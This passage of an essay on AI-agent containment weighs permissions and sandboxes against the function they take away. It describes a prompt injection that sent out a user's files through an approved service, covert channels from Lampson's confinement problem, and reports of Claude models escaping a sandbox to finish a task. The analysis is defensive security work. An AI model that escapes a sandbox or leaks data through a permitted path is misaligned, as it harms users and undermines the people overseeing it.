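Limits like these can remove almost all the danger. If an agent has permission to make only one payment of $1,240 to one supplier today, only that payment can go wrong. But whoever wrote the permission had already decided whom to pay, how much and when, which was most of the job. Little is lost if those decisions already exist in some record, but an agent that is supposed to make them has almost nothing left to do.

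A permission can also allow more than the person granting it realizes. In a case that an outside party reported to Anthropic, instructions hidden in a file caused Cowork to send out other files from the user's folder through Anthropic's own online service, which Cowork must reach to work. Nothing broke out of the virtual machine, and the network filter correctly recognized an approved address. Anthropic concluded that approving an address allows every function of the service behind it, and changed the filter to pass only requests that belong to the user's own session. This closed the route without cutting Cowork off from the service, but Anthropic had not seen the need for it before the report.

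The problem is older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a program that handles a customer's confidential data and might leak it to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical" because it would forbid even requests to the operating system. The program could also hide data in information it legitimately sends, such as the copy of the bill that its owner must receive.

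Lampson's solution was to let the customer set the bill and let the program's owner reject it, much as companies buy goods with purchase orders. An easier measure was to restrict the form of the bill so that it could carry only a few bits or tens of bits of hidden data, which is too little to leak a document but enough to leak the answer to a yes-or-no question.

Permissions that are harmless individually can also become dangerous together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may have the authority to approve another agent's access. Parisel offers a mathematical method for finding such combinations but does not measure how often they cause harm.

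Small actions can also add up. A limit of $500 per payment still allows 100 payments, or $50,000. A daily limit would solve that problem, but it is harder to say how many customer records are too many for an agent to read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on such accumulation among the main unsolved problems.

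### Working out access from the request

An agent's needs may be easier to predict than a human employee's. Noyan argues that companies grant employees access by role because tailoring access to each task would take people too much time. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions in well under a second. Noyan's system removed nearly all the excess access in its test, but some tasks lost a permission they needed.

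Part of that loss comes from the system's mistakes, which a better model could reduce. But a request usually states the goal, not the steps needed to reach it. The request to fix the shop's invoice dates didn't mention the missing library, so even a perfect model could not have learned about it from the request alone. Noyan's system does not handle tasks that need more access as the agent works, and it would grant too much access if an attacker altered the task description.

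However, the permissions can change during a task. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call when the agent makes it. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for agents, gives an example from JavaScript projects. Installing packages requires network access and permission to write to the packages folder, but the tests that follow should have neither. A single set of rules for both steps would either block the installation or give the tests too much access.

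Someone or something still has to make these decisions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users control an agent's permissions. None fully achieved all three qualities they looked for: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that does not depend on an AI's judgment. The five commercial agents they tried often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by an AI that users had little ability to inspect or control.

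Listing what an agent needs to access is hard today, but this is the weakest part of the argument because people and programs can get better at predicting access and adjusting it during a task. Those improvements would not similarly reduce the exposure of whatever the agent must change.

### Where agents differ from fixed programs

An ordinary program usually fails when a boundary blocks it. WinZip, for example, did not try another way to add its entry to Explorer's menu. An agent can look for another way. The agents on the locked-down Linux computers did this when they found a blocked statistics package in an approved repository. An agent can also explain what it needs and ask for it. It should therefore lose less function than a fixed program behind the same boundary.

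But an agent may also find routes that nobody meant to leave open. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions nobody thought to write down. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a sandbox gives complete protection only if every relevant effect passes through it. A helper tool that runs outside the sandbox can defeat it. A calendar program would try that tool only if its code already contained instructions to do so, but an agent might discover it while solving another problem.

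*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) warns that agents' abilities may make sandboxes designed for traditional software ineffective. It proposes showing users the sandbox's condition, including any evidence of leaks. Anthropic's experience up to May 2026 was less alarming, since the established isolation tools held, although its own additions failed. Agents still read files, open network connections and start processes like other software, and a kernel that correctly enforces a rule does so however clever the program is. An agent's ingenuity matters where the rule has a gap or the kernel has a flaw.

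A driver is easier to vet than an agent because its code is fixed. The driver's maker can test it, other people can review it, and a digital signature lets the computer confirm that it is loading the same code. An agent's behavior depends on what it reads, and reviewers cannot check every page it might read. An agent that worked safely one day may leak a file the next because a web page contained a prompt injection.

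New data can change a driver's behavior too, as it did in the CrowdStrike failure. CrowdStrike wrote that data and could have tested it first, whereas an agent reads text from anyone who can send an email or publish a web page.

When isolation breaks ordinary software, engineers often repair it by checking a component once and installing it outside the boundary. This would be unwise with an agent, but it still works for the tools the agent uses. A payment service or a driver installer can be unchanging code that people review in advance, even if the agent that calls it is unpredictable.

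### Three tasks

The table shows how the tradeoff works out for three jobs.

| Task | Access it needs | Best available boundary | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring a code repository | The code, downloaded libraries, and a database for the tests | A virtual machine with a copy of the code, a test database, and network access only for installing libraries; a person merges the result | The project, to errors that the tests and the reviewer miss |
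| Paying an invoice | The invoice, the matching order, and a way to pay | A payment service that pays known suppliers once per order, in the amount ordered | The money committed to open orders |
| Repairing a printer that needs a new driver | The printer's status and settings, a list of drivers, and a way to install one | An installer outside the boundary that accepts only signed drivers from an approved catalog | Printing on that computer, and the whole computer if the driver runs in the kernel |

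**Refactoring** means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Good tests can check much of the agent's work, which leaves less for the reviewer to do. But tests often need a local database or a company's internal services. In *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, O’Shei (2026) warns that when tests fail because the sandbox blocks these, developers are tempted to allow one exception after another until no isolation remains. A database of invented records would avoid this, but someone has to build it. The sandbox's protection also ends when the code is merged. After that, the code, including any flaw the reviewer missed, runs with whatever access the product has.

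**Paying an invoice** means spending real money based on an untrusted document. The invoice could contain a prompt injection or a fraudster's bank details, and Unit 42 lists approving incorrect financial actions among the things a compromised agent could do. A company can guard against this by having the agent match the invoice to an order and send the payment service only the order number. The service then takes the amount from the order and the bank details from the company's records, so nothing written in the invoice can change either. This resembles Lampson's purchase-order scheme.

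The company could still pay for chairs that never arrived. The boundary also blocks some legitimate payments. If delivery added $70 to the bill, or the supplier really did change banks, the service will refuse and a person will have to sort it out. An ordinary program could have paid the invoices that match their orders. The agent's judgment would be most useful for the exceptions, which this boundary blocks. To settle them itself, the agent would need permission to change amounts or bank details, which a fraudster would also want it to have.

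To repair a printer, an agent has to change the real computer. It could install a driver in a virtual machine and print from there, but the computer's other programs still couldn't use the printer. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed would be "very, very extremely careful" about letting an agent install drivers or change system settings, and would probably do it personally. In their survey, 56.1% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they would never give an agent administrator's rights.

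The agent does not need those rights if a broker has them. It can read the printer's error, choose a driver from the catalog and ask the broker to install it. A prompt injection could make the agent choose the wrong driver, and the printer might then stay broken until somebody restored the old one, but the agent could not supply its own code. Most of the remaining danger comes from the driver, and running the driver in user mode would reduce it. This arrangement fails if the printer is so old that its only driver is on a website outside the catalog.

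Application virtualization could not install drivers, but an agent that installs them may be easier to contain than one that pays invoices. Such an agent only has to choose among fixed pieces of code that other people have checked.

### Which agents will be cheap to contain

These tasks suggest that an agent will lose little from containment when people or tests can check its result with much less work than it took to produce, and can undo it if it is wrong. Coding with good tests, analyzing data and drafting documents all qualify. An agent that runs a live server or corresponds with people will lose a lot, because each action takes effect before the next one begins and the actions cannot all be held for one review at the end.

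For agents that spend money, the loss from isolation should depend on whether a reliable record already shows what each payment ought to be. A company with purchase orders can use the payment service described above. A freelancer whose only record of a purchase is an email thread would have to check each payment or trust the agent.

Better models should lose less function to missing access, because they will predict more accurately what they need and find more of the permitted ways to get it. But they should not make a boundary any better at protecting the things a task must change. The gap between restricted and unrestricted agents should therefore narrow on tasks that produce a file, but on tasks that change a live account, it should narrow only as far as people allow more exposure, write more precise permissions or trust the model's judgment more. If restricted agents caught up just as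 quickly on live-account tasks without any of these changes, the argument would be wrong about why isolation limits them.

Serious incidents should also come more often from access that the boundary allows than from broken boundaries. Anthropic says two of its most instructive incidents, the leak through its own service and the internal test in which a researcher tricked a colleague, involved data leaving by a permitted path. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since a company may never notice a broken boundary. If the prediction is right, narrower permissions from banks and email services, such as permission to draft a message but not send it, could reduce the danger more than stronger sandboxes from operating system makers.

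### Why people switch containment off

Giving an agent more access brings benefits every day, while the harm it can cause is rare and may fall on someone else, such as a customer whose data leaks. Unit 42 expects efficiency gains to make companies accept more risk. It advises strict limits on access, but also says companies must ask how few controls they can impose without seriously undermining the return on their investment.

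Individual users face the same temptation. One practitioner, who sometimes bypassed permissions altogether, told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every 10 seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Knowing about the danger does not seem to prevent this. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve freely may see more go wrong, so the difference does not show that knowledge makes people careless.

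Most people do keep some controls on agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed about 1,100 developers and other professionals in April 2026 and found that 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to a system, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

But requiring approval helps only if people refuse the bad requests. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped. Those who could write rules beforehand blocked fewer of these actions than people who approved each action or relied on an AI reviewer. For most rules, the people writing them had chosen to be asked later.

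People have less reason to remove a boundary that saves them work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission if the agent was in a controlled or isolated environment. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. A coding sandbox provides some of this and reduces the number of approval prompts, so developers have a reason to keep it.

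The payment service is less useful to its users because it sends every unusual invoice back to a person. A manager with 200 unpaid invoices and suppliers calling about them can clear the invoices today by letting the agent change amounts and bank details. If one of those changes is fraudulent, the company may not find out until the real supplier asks for its money.
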